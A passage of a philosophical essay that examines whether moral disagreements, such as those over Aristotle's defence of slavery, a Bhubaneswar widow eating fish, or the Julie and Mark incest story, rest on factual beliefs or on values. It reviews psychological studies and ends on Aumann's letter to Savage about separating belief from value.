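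If habit is the main obstacle, the correction test can mislead when it measures only conduct. A man who keeps eating pork after learning that pigs are clever may have relied on the belief that they were stupid as one of several reasons he found pork acceptable. If so, the correction weakened his case for eating it, but not enough to change what he ate. A fairer test would correct the belief and also make it easy to act on the correction, for instance by offering him a substitute that tastes like pork and costs the same. If he switches after learning about pigs, and would not have switched otherwise, his eating pork rested partly on what he believed about them.

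To find out whether the belief is motivated, we should reverse the test by changing what a person eats and seeing whether the belief changes. A man might insist that pigs feel almost nothing. By the supposition test he has made only a factual error, since few people would object to his eating pigs if he were right. If he then eats the substitute for a year, learns nothing new about pigs, and comes to think that they feel quite a lot, he probably believed otherwise because he wanted to eat pork.

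## Slavery and claims of natural inferiority: cause or excuse?

Slaveholders had much to gain from believing that the people they owned could not run their own lives. Some philosophers nevertheless treat that belief as an honest mistake. They think many defenders of slavery shared our values and would have condemned slavery if they had known the facts.

In 2014 the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood wrote that Aristotle defended slavery because he believed non-Greeks were so inferior mentally that they were better off as slaves of Greeks, and that research has since refuted this belief. Smyth (2019) quotes and criticises the passage in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*. Other moral realists have made broader claims. David Brink wrote that many moral disagreements depend on disagreements about nonmoral facts, and Russ Shafer-Landau wrote that agreement on those facts would remove much moral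 disagreement. Richard Boyd thought it would remove almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues.

Boyd's prediction looks too strong. Moral philosophers should know the relevant facts about as well as anyone, yet in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, Sampson describes their moral disagreements as widespread and intractable. Wedgwood could still be right about Aristotle.

### Aristotle's natural slave

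Most Greeks of Aristotle's time apparently saw no need to justify slavery. According to the blog post *A moral test*, the philosopher Bernard Williams held that they thought their society could not do without slaves, hoped never to become slaves themselves, and otherwise ignored the problem. Schofield, in *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery*, says they probably looked down on slaves, but adds that being a slave does not bring out the best in people. A Greek who saw a slave cringe could easily think the cringing justified slavery, when slavery had caused it.

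A few people did object. The orator Alcidamas said that nature had made nobody a slave, and Aristotle, in *Politics*, reports the view that slavery exists only by law and is therefore unjust. He partly agrees, because a city that enslaves its prisoners of war may enslave people who do not deserve it. But he thinks that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow another person's reasoning but unable to reason or plan ahead for themselves. Aristotle argues that slavery keeps both master and slave safe, because the master can plan and the slave can carry out the plan. He compares such slaves to tame animals, which he thinks are better off under human rule, and concludes that slavery is "both expedient and right" for them.

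To defend Athenian slavery, Aristotle also needed to believe that the slaves in Athens were natural slaves. Most of them were not Greek, and he quotes with apparent approval a line of poetry saying that Greeks should rule barbarians. Schofield thinks that Aristotle accepted this belief more or less unthinkingly, as a man of his class would, but that his theory was honest philosophy. Aristotle's main purpose was to show, against Plato, that ruling slaves differs in kind from governing citizens. The theory could have embarrassed slaveholders, because anyone who took it seriously would have to ask whether his own slave was too shrewd to be a natural slave.

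El Nabolsy (2019), in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, replies that Aristotle could not accept that natural slaves were rare, because the citizens of his ideal city need leisure to develop virtue and somebody else has to farm. Modern estimates put slaves at between 15% and 40% of the population of Athens. Aristotle also had evidence that non-Greeks could plan. He wrote favourably about the constitution of Carthage and classed Cyrus, who led the Persian revolt against the Medes, among kings who rule for the common good.

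Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, reads Aristotle as claiming that natural slaves lack only the ability to work out for themselves how to live, so a people could build cities and ships and still be slaves by nature. This narrower claim is less absurd, which helps to explain how an intelligent man could believe it. But Heath's reading makes Wedgwood's account less convincing, because it is harder to see why people with a narrower defect would be better off as someone's property.

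### Whether "inferior" states a fact

Smyth first objects that many of these beliefs were never purely factual. He starts with abortion. Both sides agree that it is seriously wrong to kill a person, but they disagree about whether a fetus is one. People usually decide whether to call something a person partly by deciding how others ought to treat it. If so, the disagreement about the word "person" repeats the moral disagreement and cannot explain it.

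He thinks that "human" often works the same way. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human, and he called Jews brute beasts. But he was scolding Jews directly for refusing to believe, so he must have thought they could understand an argument. His stated reason was that they denied the Son of God. As Smyth points out, Jews do deny that Jesus was divine, so this factual belief is true. Teaching Peter biology therefore could not have corrected his view.

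This objection works less well against Aristotle, who calls the slave a human being and a possession in the same sentence. Whether someone can plan ahead is also a factual question, which we could answer by observing that person. But Wedgwood attributes to Aristotle the belief that non-Greeks are so inferior that slavery is in their interests. That belief includes a judgement about what makes a life go well. Someone who thinks freedom is worth having even for people who use it badly would reject it without disputing any claim about intelligence.

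### Smyth's arithmetic

Even when a belief is clearly factual, it may not be the reason for the moral view it accompanies. Smyth imagines someone who says that we ought to exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. The argument is valid if we assume that we ought to exterminate whatever spreads disease. But the speaker is probably just disgusted, and would want the cockroaches dead even if they were clean. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt believes that most moral judgements start as intuitions, which people then defend with whatever reasons they can find. Smyth makes the same point about supporters of the death penalty. He is right about most of them but too sweeping, since a large minority told pollsters that they would change their minds if executions did not deter.

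To illustrate how rarely factual ignorance could explain a disagreement, he supposes that 75% of moral beliefs come from intuition and 25% from factual beliefs. For any two people who disagree, the chance that both rely on intuition is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that both rely on factual beliefs is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. He infers that factual ignorance can definitively explain away only 6% of moral disagreements.

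The 75% is his own assumption, which he considers conservative because Haidt speaks of the great majority of moral judgements. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that what one person relies on tells us nothing about what the other relies on. But people who disagree are arguing about the same subject. If they are arguing about whether to build a dam, both are likely to care about what the dam will do, and if they are arguing about whether to burn a flag, both may be relying on their feelings. Let *r* be the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both people always rely on the same kind of reason. Then

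P(both factual) = 0.25² + *r* × 0.25 × 0.75

| Correlation *r* | Both rely on intuition | One of each | Both rely on factual beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Smyth's assumption) | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 67.5% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |

A positive correlation could therefore raise his 6% to as much as 25%. It would also raise the share of disagreements in which both people rely on intuition, which helps his argument. If moral disputes were usually between an expert and an outraged public, the correlation would be negative and the 6% would shrink.

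Smyth has more trouble with disagreements in which only one person relies on a factual belief. He sets them aside in a footnote, granting that factual ignorance explains some of them. Yet the disagreement between Aristotle and a modern reader about slavery may be of this kind. Smyth says that his own opposition to slavery is probably rooted in emotion and intuition. If Wedgwood is right, Aristotle's support for slavery rested on a false belief, so correcting Aristotle would end the disagreement even though the modern reader's view never depended on any such factual belief. To find out whether Wedgwood is right, we need evidence about what slaveholders did when a justification failed, which the calculation does not provide.

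### Which came first

English colonists in Virginia had partly justified enslaving Africans on the grounds that they were heathens. By the middle of the seventeenth century some slaves had become Christians, and a few used this to claim their freedom in court. If slavery had rested on the belief that slaves were heathens, we would expect the colonists to have freed the converts. Instead, the colonial assembly passed a law in 1667 declaring that baptism did not make a slave free.

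The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery caused racism. He held that planters first tried Native Americans and poor Europeans who had signed away several years of work, then bought Africans because their labour was cheap. The American historian Barbara Fields argued in 1990 that Americans came to need a theory of race after their Revolution. Slavery needs no special explanation in a society where nearly everyone answers to some superior, but people who have declared that all men have a right to liberty must explain why slaves are unfree. They can do so by saying that slaves are a different kind of men.

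Other historians found earlier evidence of contempt for Africans. Winthrop Jordan collected English examples from the sixteenth century, before England had plantation colonies, and James Sweet traced such attitudes in Spain and Portugal to before Columbus sailed. David Eltis objected to the economic argument. He calculated that Europeans could have shipped their own convicts and vagrants to America as slaves more cheaply than they bought Africans, yet they never did. They must already have had some idea of whom they could enslave, but it need not have been a belief about anyone's abilities. If Europeans simply cared more about other Europeans, Eltis's evidence counts against Williams but does not support Wedgwood.

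Aristotle's theory was much older than the Atlantic slave trade, but it didn't cause the trade. El Nabolsy describes how King Ferdinand's jurists adopted the theory when they had to defend Spanish rule in the Americas, and declared the native peoples slaves by nature.

Alexander Stephens, the Confederate vice president, also described the theory of racial inequality as newer than the practice of slavery. In his *Corner Stone Speech*, given in Savannah in March 1861, a few weeks before the Civil War began, he said the new Confederate government was the first in history to rest on the inequality of the races. He said that Thomas Jefferson and most leading statesmen of Jefferson's time had thought enslaving Africans violated the laws of nature, and that many people had still not accepted that the races were unequal twenty years before the speech. If he was right, Americans had owned slaves for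 generations without agreeing on any such theory. But Stephens was praising his government for its originality, so he may have exaggerated. Jefferson himself had said in the 1780s that he suspected black people were inferior.

Even if claims of natural inferiority began as an excuse for slavery, some people may later have supported slavery because they believed those claims. A white boy who grew up in Georgia in the 1850s could have heard from every adult he trusted that black people could not look after themselves, and his support for slavery could then have rested on that belief.

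Economists have studied how far support for slavery depended on money. In *Identity Politics*, Rosenberg summarises his research with Federico Masera on the American South between 1810 and 1860. As settlers moved west and opened new land, slave labour became less profitable in some of the older counties. An earlier version of the study, *Tell Me What You Grow and I'll Tell You What You Think*, reports that areas losing their advantage in cotton over wheat used fewer slaves and became less likely to defend slavery in Congress or vote for secession. Newspapers there also printed less in favour of slavery.

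Three quarters of southern white men owned no slaves, and slaveholders' votes account for only about 30% of the change. Rosenberg attributes the rest largely to the planters' power over other white people. Planters paid white labourers higher wages and influenced the local papers, and they took that influence with them when they moved to better cotton land. The study did not measure what anyone believed about black people's abilities. A labourer may have stopped believing that black people were inferior once the local paper stopped printing the claim, or he may have believed it all along and stopped supporting slavery when his wages no longer depended on a planter. In either case, the belief alone was not enough to keep his support.

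Racial hatred continued after emancipation, when there was no longer any slavery to excuse. Rosenberg and his colleagues found more lynchings and more support for segregation in the communities the Civil War had hit hardest. They argue that families passed on their resentment through memorials and schoolbooks.

### What abolitionists argued about

If a false belief in inferiority had been the main support of slavery, we would expect abolitionists to have spent most of their effort refuting it. They did put some effort into this. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer, sent Jefferson his almanac with a letter reproaching him for owning slaves. In 1854 Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, gave a lecture attacking scientists who claimed that black people were a separate and lower kind of human.

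But the best-known campaign, against the British slave trade, relied heavily on other facts. Thomas Clarkson interviewed sailors and collected shackles and thumbscrews, and in 1788 campaigners published a diagram of how a slave ship, the *Brookes*, packed people into its hold. Many Britons had known little about the voyage. They may well have changed their minds because they corrected a belief, but that belief was about what happened on the ships, not about African intelligence.

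Douglass had refused to argue that slaves were human, since slaveholders already admitted it, in a speech about the Fourth of July two years before his lecture on race. Virginia punished black people with death for seventy-two crimes, and criminal punishment presupposes that people can be responsible for what they do. Southern states also forbade people to teach slaves to read. Those laws would have been pointless if slaves could not learn, so the legislators who passed them evidently believed they could.

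### If the claim had been true

Defenders of slavery made only a factual error, by the supposition test, if slavery would have been acceptable had they been right about the facts. Stephens came close to applying this test to the abolitionists when he said their conclusions would be "logical and just" if black people really were equal to white people. This suggests he accepted that equals should have equal rights. But to defend slavery he also needed the principle that people may own anyone who is not their equal, which does not follow from the first.

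In 1809 Jefferson wrote to the French bishop Henri Grégoire that whatever talents black people had were no measure of their rights, since Isaac Newton's being cleverer than other men did not make him their owner. Jefferson owned slaves at the time and continued to own them, so correcting his doubts about black people's abilities would hardly have been enough to change his conduct.

Aristotle claimed much more than a difference in talent. Suppose he was right that some adults cannot plan their lives at all. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities cannot, and they often need somebody to make decisions for them. Modern law gives them guardians, who must act in their interests and may not sell them. But Aristotle says later in the *Politics* that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and only incidentally for the slave's. Schofield asks why natural slaves should not instead be ruled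 as a father rules his children, for the good of the ruled. El Nabolsy argues that Aristotle's own psychology supports a similar conclusion. Aristotle thinks that desire can listen to reason without possessing it, and that reason should therefore govern desire as a king or statesman would. He describes the natural slave in almost the same words, but puts him under a master.

Schofield replies on Aristotle's behalf that we restrain children so that they can one day form their own plans, but natural slaves never will. On this view, they might live better by sharing in a household's work and friendships than by sitting idle in an institution. That is a decent argument for giving such people useful work, but someone who accepts it could still refuse to let one person own another. So Aristotle seems to have made an error of value as well as a factual one, at least by the standards of nearly everyone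 today. Wedgwood could defend his account only by supposing that slavery was better for these people than any alternative, including a kind guardian, and that supposition already contains most of what we would dispute.

The slavery that Stephens defended fails the test more clearly, because a mother's low intelligence would not have been a reason to sell her children.

### Whether ignorance excuses

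We usually excuse people for harm they cause through a factual mistake. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, gives the example of Anne, who kills Bill by spooning poison into his coffee, thinking it is sugar. Anne is blameless unless she was careless about her beliefs, for instance by not listening when her roommate warned her that the rat poison looked like sugar.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues that moral ignorance can excuse people in the same way. In 2003 he asked readers to consider a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, where everybody took slavery for granted. He would have needed to be a moral genius to see that it was wrong. Rosen thinks we can blame someone for acting out of ignorance only if he is to blame for being ignorant, and this man had thought about right and wrong as much as anyone could reasonably ask of him. It therefore seems unfair to blame him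 for not seeing that slavery was wrong.

Harman disagrees. Anne did not know she was poisoning Bill, but the slaveholder knew he was keeping slaves. He also knew that slavery was a dreadful fate, and considered himself lucky that his side had won the war. Harman thinks people are to blame when they act wrongly because they care too little about things that really matter. Anne cares about not killing Bill. Harman compares her with Carl, who belongs to a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty is the only moral value. Carl kills a shopkeeper who refuses to pay for protection and thinks he has done his duty, but few of us would excuse him because of that belief.

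However, Carl knows that most people think murder for money is wrong, while Rosen's slaveholder has never heard anyone say that slavery is wrong. Harman admits this difference but replies that Carl has answers to his critics and has thought about morality as carefully as Rosen requires, so Rosen's view should excuse him too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that sincerity and reflection are enough to excuse a person. But the slaveholder still seems less blameworthy than a Virginian of 1850 who had read the abolitionists and burned their pamphlets.

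Michele Moody-Adams doubts that Rosen's kind of slaveholder was typical. In a 1994 article she argued that people often choose not to know what they could and should know, which she calls affected ignorance. A slaveholder could have learned that something was wrong by asking his slaves. If he avoided asking because he would not have liked the answer, his ignorance is a poor excuse, whether it was about morality or about his slaves' abilities.

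Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* points out that nobody blames Aristotle for thinking that the brain's main job is to cool the blood. He had no good way to find out what the brain does, but he had slaves in his own house and could see whether they were able to plan. In his will he arranged for some of them to go free.

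## A widow who eats fish and siblings who sleep together: judgements that may hide factual beliefs

Aristotle wrote down the beliefs behind his defence of slavery, so his critics know what to check. Other moral judgements seem to involve no factual belief. In the 1980s, people in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar told researchers that it is seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish, and few Americans could name a fact that would make it wrong. Many Americans condemn a brother and sister who sleep together, even after an interviewer assures them that it did no harm. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such judgements are independent of the facts, and much of the argument has been about what the people who made them believed.

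### Thirty-nine stories

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel holds that children everywhere learn to distinguish morality from custom. American children say that hitting someone is wrong even in a country where adults allow it, but that going to school without a uniform is wrong only if the school requires one. Turiel thinks they judge the two differently because they can see for themselves that hitting hurts.

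The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that people everywhere draw this line in the same place. For *Culture and moral development* (1987), he, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen, from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. Jonathan Haidt later put the total at 600 interviews, 240 of them in Hyde Park, 240 with Brahmans and 120 with people of low caste.

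The interviewers described 39 acts, many of which broke local rules about food, clothing or the roles of men and women. They asked whether each act was wrong and how serious it was. To find out whether people saw a rule as mere custom, they also asked whether it should apply everywhere and whether a society could change it if most people wanted to.

Brahman children thought the worst of the 39 acts was an eldest son getting his hair cut and eating chicken the day after his father died. They also ranked a widow eating fish two or three times a week among the worst. People in Bhubaneswar generally saw nothing wrong with a husband beating his wife for going to the cinema without his permission, which appalled the Americans. Both groups thought it wrong to kick a sleeping dog or break a promise to a child.

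All the Indian groups treated the rules about food, dress and sex roles as moral obligations that hold for everyone, while the Americans regarded some of them as conventions. Shweder's team concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention.

### What the fish was supposed to do

Turiel replied the same year, with Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) summarises the reply. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and so offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans who know nothing of these beliefs see only an arbitrary rule about food. Turiel and his colleagues call such beliefs "informational assumptions", and their argument is Duncker's point about the meaning of acts.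 Americans and Indians presumably agree that it is wrong to insult one's husband, but disagree about whether eating fish insults him.

If all of this is true, and the husband's spirit will know and suffer, an American might agree that the widow should consider his feelings. But a man who suffers because his former wife has remarried has no right to stop her, and most Americans would probably say the same of a dead husband. Belief in spirits alone also doesn't explain why orthodox Hindu custom has been much stricter with widows than with widowers, since wives presumably have spirits too. The beliefs explain why anyone connects fish with a dead husband, but condemning the widow also requires a view, which many Americans would reject, about how much a wife owes her husband after his death.

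Testing how much the judgement rests on the beliefs would require changing them. Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, asked people to judge an act and then to suppose different facts about it, and they tended to change their judgements to fit. This is easy to imagine with spanking, since a parent who approves of it because it teaches children to behave has little reason to approve if it teaches them nothing. It is less obvious that a Brahman would approve of the widow's meal if he supposed that fish had no effect on desire.

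Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, got the opposite result. American conservatives and liberals answered questions about what matters morally while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In a second study they read about a government that violated the rights of a minority in the United States, Iran or an invented country called Kasbara. Their judgements did not differ significantly between countries in either study. Rampy concludes that people judge by intuition and use facts to justify the judgement afterwards. But changing the name of a country is an indirect way to change a belief. Some readers may think that no government should persecute minorities, in which case their beliefs about Iran should not affect their answers.

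### Shweder's answer

Shweder later argued that people moralise about more than harm. He distinguished three moral codes, which societies use to different degrees. The ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community concerns duty, respect and the obligations of a person's role, such as son or widow. In the ethics of divinity, people are spiritual beings who should stay pure, and acts that degrade them are wrong even if nobody is harmed. If he is right, people in Bhubaneswar could learn that fish has no effect on desire and still think that a widow who eats it defiles herself or fails in her role.

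The way some widows talk supports him. Marginal Revolution's *Status competition, rural Indian style* (2006) quotes Shweder on widows in Hindu villages who compete over which of them is purest. They say they eat no fish or eggs and won't even enter the house of someone who has eaten meat. Visiting a meat eater does not stimulate anyone's appetite, so Turiel's explanation of why widows avoid fish does not explain why they avoid these visits. However, a widow might believe that impurity passes from one person to another, which would also be a factual belief.

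Wainryb (2005) objects in *Moral Development in Culture* that Shweder writes as if a whole town held one view. In 1998 he and Usha Menon described women in Bhubaneswar who felt unappreciated and showed it by dragging their feet, complaining loudly and withholding advice. Menon and Shweder still saw these women as actively upholding a moral order that ranks chastity, duty and self-discipline above liberty and equality. Wainryb thinks this trivialises their discontent. She found that most girls and women in a Druze community called the demands of fathers and husbands unfair. People with little power also often say they should comply with rules they consider unjust.

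A widow who tells an interviewer that widows must not eat fish may mean that eating it is wrong, or that her in-laws would make her life miserable if she did. Wainryb's objection also counts against Turiel's reply to Shweder, because Turiel too relies on what "people in Bhubaneswar" believe about fish. Some of them may repeat the belief because it is respectable to do so.

### Offences without victims

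Haidt and his Brazilian colleagues Silvia Koller and Maria Dias thought Turiel had found a real fault in Shweder's study. Shweder's team had wanted to show that people can treat rules about food and dress as moral, but the acts they used meant different things in the two countries they compared. So Haidt's team wrote stories about acts that would offend people in both Brazil and the United States without hurting anyone, and asked each participant whether anyone was hurt.

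In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, but is then too busy to go. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister like to kiss each other passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

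The 360 participants came from Philadelphia, from Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and from Recife in the poor northeast. Half were adults and half were children aged ten to twelve. Within each city the researchers compared richer people with poorer ones, and the richer adults were all university students. Interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether either custom was bad. Anyone who said yes was treating the act as wrong everywhere.

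| Adults | Stories in which they saw any harm | Stories they judged wrong everywhere | The same, counting only stories they called harmless and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 14% | 10% |

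The poorer adults and the students in Philadelphia saw harm about equally often, but the poorer adults were more than four times as likely to call the acts wrong everywhere. Half of them would have stopped or punished the woman with the flag, while none of the students would have. Leaving out the stories in which people saw harm made little difference. Haidt and colleagues conclude that beliefs about harm do not explain the disagreement. Strength of feeling does not explain it either, since the Philadelphia students said that 65% of the acts would bother them, slightly more than the poorer adults in Recife did. The students apparently did not think their disgust entitled them to condemn an act.

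This is good evidence of a difference in values, and better than Brandt's, because the researchers asked everyone about the belief most likely to explain the disagreement. But they asked about only one kind of belief. Someone may say that nobody in the story was hurt and still believe that a country falls apart when its citizens use the flag as a rag.

Some participants may also have given the answers they thought respectable. The poorer adults in Porto Alegre were maids, gardeners and other labourers who worked in the homes of the students taking part. A maid questioned by a classmate of her employer's son might say she disapproves of everything on the list. The poorer children in Recife called 93% of the offensive acts wrong everywhere, but 80% also said this about a man who eats with his hands after washing them. It is hard to tell whether the children had unusually broad moral views or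 were trying to please an adult.

People sometimes mentioned harm they had probably just thought of. One child condemned the woman with the flag and then suggested, hesitantly, that the rags might clog the drain. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether an act bothered someone matched whether they called it universally wrong in 70% of cases. Whether they saw harm matched that judgement in only 56%. Both findings fit Haidt's view that people usually judge first and find reasons afterwards.

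### Julie and Mark

In 2000, Haidt tested this idea with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in an unpublished study of 31 students at the University of Virginia. In the best-known of their stories, Julie and her brother Mark are travelling in France and decide to make love because they think it would be interesting. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

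Only 20% of the students said at first that it was all right for the siblings to sleep together. An interviewer then argued with the rest. If they mentioned inbreeding, he reminded them of the contraception, and if they said the siblings would suffer emotionally, he pointed out that in the story they don't. By the end, 32% said it was all right. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but could not explain why. Haidt's team called this moral dumbfounding, the "stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

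The interview looks like a thorough correction test. A pollster who removes one belief at a time can miss that a judgement rests on several, but this interviewer had an answer to every factual reason the students gave. If the students still condemned the siblings, their judgement apparently did not rest on any of those reasons.

The test works only if the students believed the story. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of it, from 0 to 100. The students readily accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that the siblings would never sleep together again (37), that their relationship would not be damaged (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four below 40.

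Next, the researchers staged the argument themselves with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the siblings. Before the interviewer's counterarguments, those who disapproved chose an average of about two reasons each from a list of five. Afterwards they chose an average of 0.28, but none had changed their verdict. An observer would have called 15 of the 21 dumbfounded, because they said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt that it was wrong.

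Yet at the end of the interview all 21 still said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of those they asked said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

Many students also gave up a reason that he had not answered, which was that the siblings *could* have been hurt. A driver who gets home safely after drinking a bottle of wine has still done something wrong, because he could have killed someone. Likewise, the good outcome for Julie and Mark does not show that they were right to take the risk.

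### How many people are really dumbfounded?

Royzman and colleagues then looked for people whose beliefs gave them no reason to condemn the siblings. They surveyed 53 students, asking for their verdicts and their beliefs four weeks apart so that they would be less likely to adjust one answer to fit the other. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still condemned the siblings. When the researchers interviewed them, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one dumbfounded student out of the original 53.

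Dividing by all 53 students makes dumbfounding look rarer than it is, because 39 of them could not have qualified. Four of the other 14 met the criteria before the interviews. McHugh, McGann and colleagues had more success finding dumbfounding in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). In interviews about four stories, participants admitted to having no reason 17% of the time, while 20% and 16% of participants did so in two computer versions.

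Three years later, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, the same team challenged Royzman's way of excluding people. Imagine that John suggests a swim and Pat says it is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says "exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but he had decided to stay at home before hearing it. Someone who doubts that Julie and Mark escaped unharmed may likewise have condemned them for a different reason. So McHugh and colleagues excluded people only if they had also written the reason down when first asked to explain their verdict.

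| Participants | Admitted having no reason | Excluding anyone who accepted a reason (Royzman's rule) | Excluding only those who also wrote it down themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

Even under Royzman's rule, the largest study found nine people who condemned the siblings and admitted they had no reason. They answered on a computer, with no interviewer to impress. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but uncommon.

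McHugh's own rule probably counts too many people as dumbfounded. A student who writes "because it's disgusting" may also think that the siblings have damaged their family, and would say so if asked. McHugh's team then widened the rule by requiring people to apply the harm principle consistently. They asked whether boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong, and anyone who said no was not counted as condemning the siblings because of harm. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study met this requirement. But a person can reasonably think that playing rugby is worth the risk of a broken collarbone and that one night of sex is not worth the risk of losing a brother.

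In the largest study, 59 of the 84 people who accepted neither reason (70%) said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, compared with only 66 of the other 418 (16%). The figures in Royzman's much smaller study were almost the same, 71% and 18%. So most people who really believed that the act was harmless, and thought that only harm could make it wrong, did not condemn it.

Royzman's rule, however, combines a belief with a value. Someone who thinks it is wrong to break a moral norm for fun, even when it hurts nobody, has a non-factual reason to condemn the siblings. If that principle is a final value, there may be no further argument for it. Similarly, nobody would call the woman with the penicillin confused if she struggled to explain why she wants her sister to live.

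In Royzman's survey, disapproval correlated more strongly with doubting that the siblings' relationship would survive intact (0.60) than with holding the principle (0.32), so the belief seems to have mattered more. The principle may itself rest partly on beliefs, since about 71% of those who held it defended it by citing bad consequences in general. They may have thought that families are safer if nobody makes exceptions.

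Haidt and Björklund reported that keeping people's minds busy with another task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts. *Moral Dumbfounding* cites a 2023 experiment by McHugh's team as further evidence of such an effect. This suggests that people can hold on to a verdict without having their reasons in mind. But the verdict may still have rested on reasons that a person busy memorising a string of digits fails to recall.

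### Beliefs that are too easy to find

Telling people that an act is harmless does not make them believe it. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found that people would not sip a glass of juice with a dead cockroach in it, even after hearing that the cockroach was sterile. Their disgust may have had nothing to do with germs, or they may not have quite trusted the researcher. Asking them how likely the juice was to make them ill would help to show which explanation is right. Gallup faced the same problem when it asked people who believed that executions deter to suppose that they do not.

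Researchers should therefore measure whether participants believe that no harm follows, as well as stipulating it, and preferably ask for a probability. Royzman's later questions let participants answer only yes or no when asked whether they were "able to believe" that no harm would follow. Someone who puts the chance of lasting damage at one in ten might answer yes and still think the risk unacceptable. Researchers could also make the happy ending more convincing by following Julie and Mark until they are eighty, with long marriages to other people and no regrets, instead of stopping the story the morning after. If people believed that version and condemned the siblings as strongly as before, fear of harm could hardly be the reason.

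Measuring a belief does not show whether the judgement rests on it. Royzman's team concede that people may infer that an act is harmful from their view that it is wrong. A student would then sincerely believe that the siblings will suffer, but only because she already condemns them, much as a man may believe that pigs feel little because he eats them. Asking about the belief weeks after the judgement does not rule this out, since she may still remember how she reacted to the story.

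Looking for hidden beliefs also carries the risk of finding them everywhere. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people perceive harm in every act they condemn. According to the blog Exploring the Problem Space, he and Pratt wrote in 2025 that "harmless wrongs do not exist", and that people see the harm in Julie and Mark's case immediately instead of inventing it afterwards. They may be right about incest, but if harm includes damage to a flag's dignity or a widow's purity, then seeing harm in an act may be no different from condemning it, and the claim that all moral judgements concern harm means very little. Turiel's defence of shared values runs a similar risk, because whenever two societies disagree, someone can propose another belief about spirits or pollution that would make the disagreement factual.

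A factual belief proposed to explain a judgement should also predict something else. If people in Bhubaneswar object to a widow eating fish because they think it will lead her to take a lover, they should mind much less when the widow is ninety and bedridden. They should also object to anything else they think has the same effect, even if no custom forbids it. An interviewer could ask about both. If people objected just as strongly to the ninety-year-old eating fish, and had no objection to a new medicine they thought would arouse a young widow, that belief about fish would explain very little of the rule.

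## Aumann's letter to Savage: why behaviour alone cannot separate belief from value

Many economists prefer watching what people choose when something is at stake to asking them questions, because people lose nothing by giving a false answer and often don't know why they act as they do. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage set out how someone's choices could in principle reveal both what they believe and what they want.

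In Savage's theory, people choose between acts, and each act leads to a consequence in each state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps a woman dry if it rains and is a needless burden if it doesn't. Savage listed rules that a reasonable person's preferences should obey, such as that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. He proved that anyone who obeys all the rules chooses as if they assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every consequence, and took the act with the highest expected utility.

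We can look for the probabilities by offering bets. Suppose we offer the woman a choice between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she bets on rain, she presumably puts its chance above one half. We can find her exact figure by replacing the coin with weighted ones until she no longer minds which bet she has. This works because $100 is worth about the same to her in wet weather as in dry.

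### The sick wife

The economist Robert Aumann thought of a bet for which that assumption fails. He described it in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in a 1987 book by the economist Jacques Drèze. A man loves his wife so much that without her he would hardly enjoy anything. She is gravely ill and needs a dangerous operation. Suppose someone offers him a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a fair coin lands heads.

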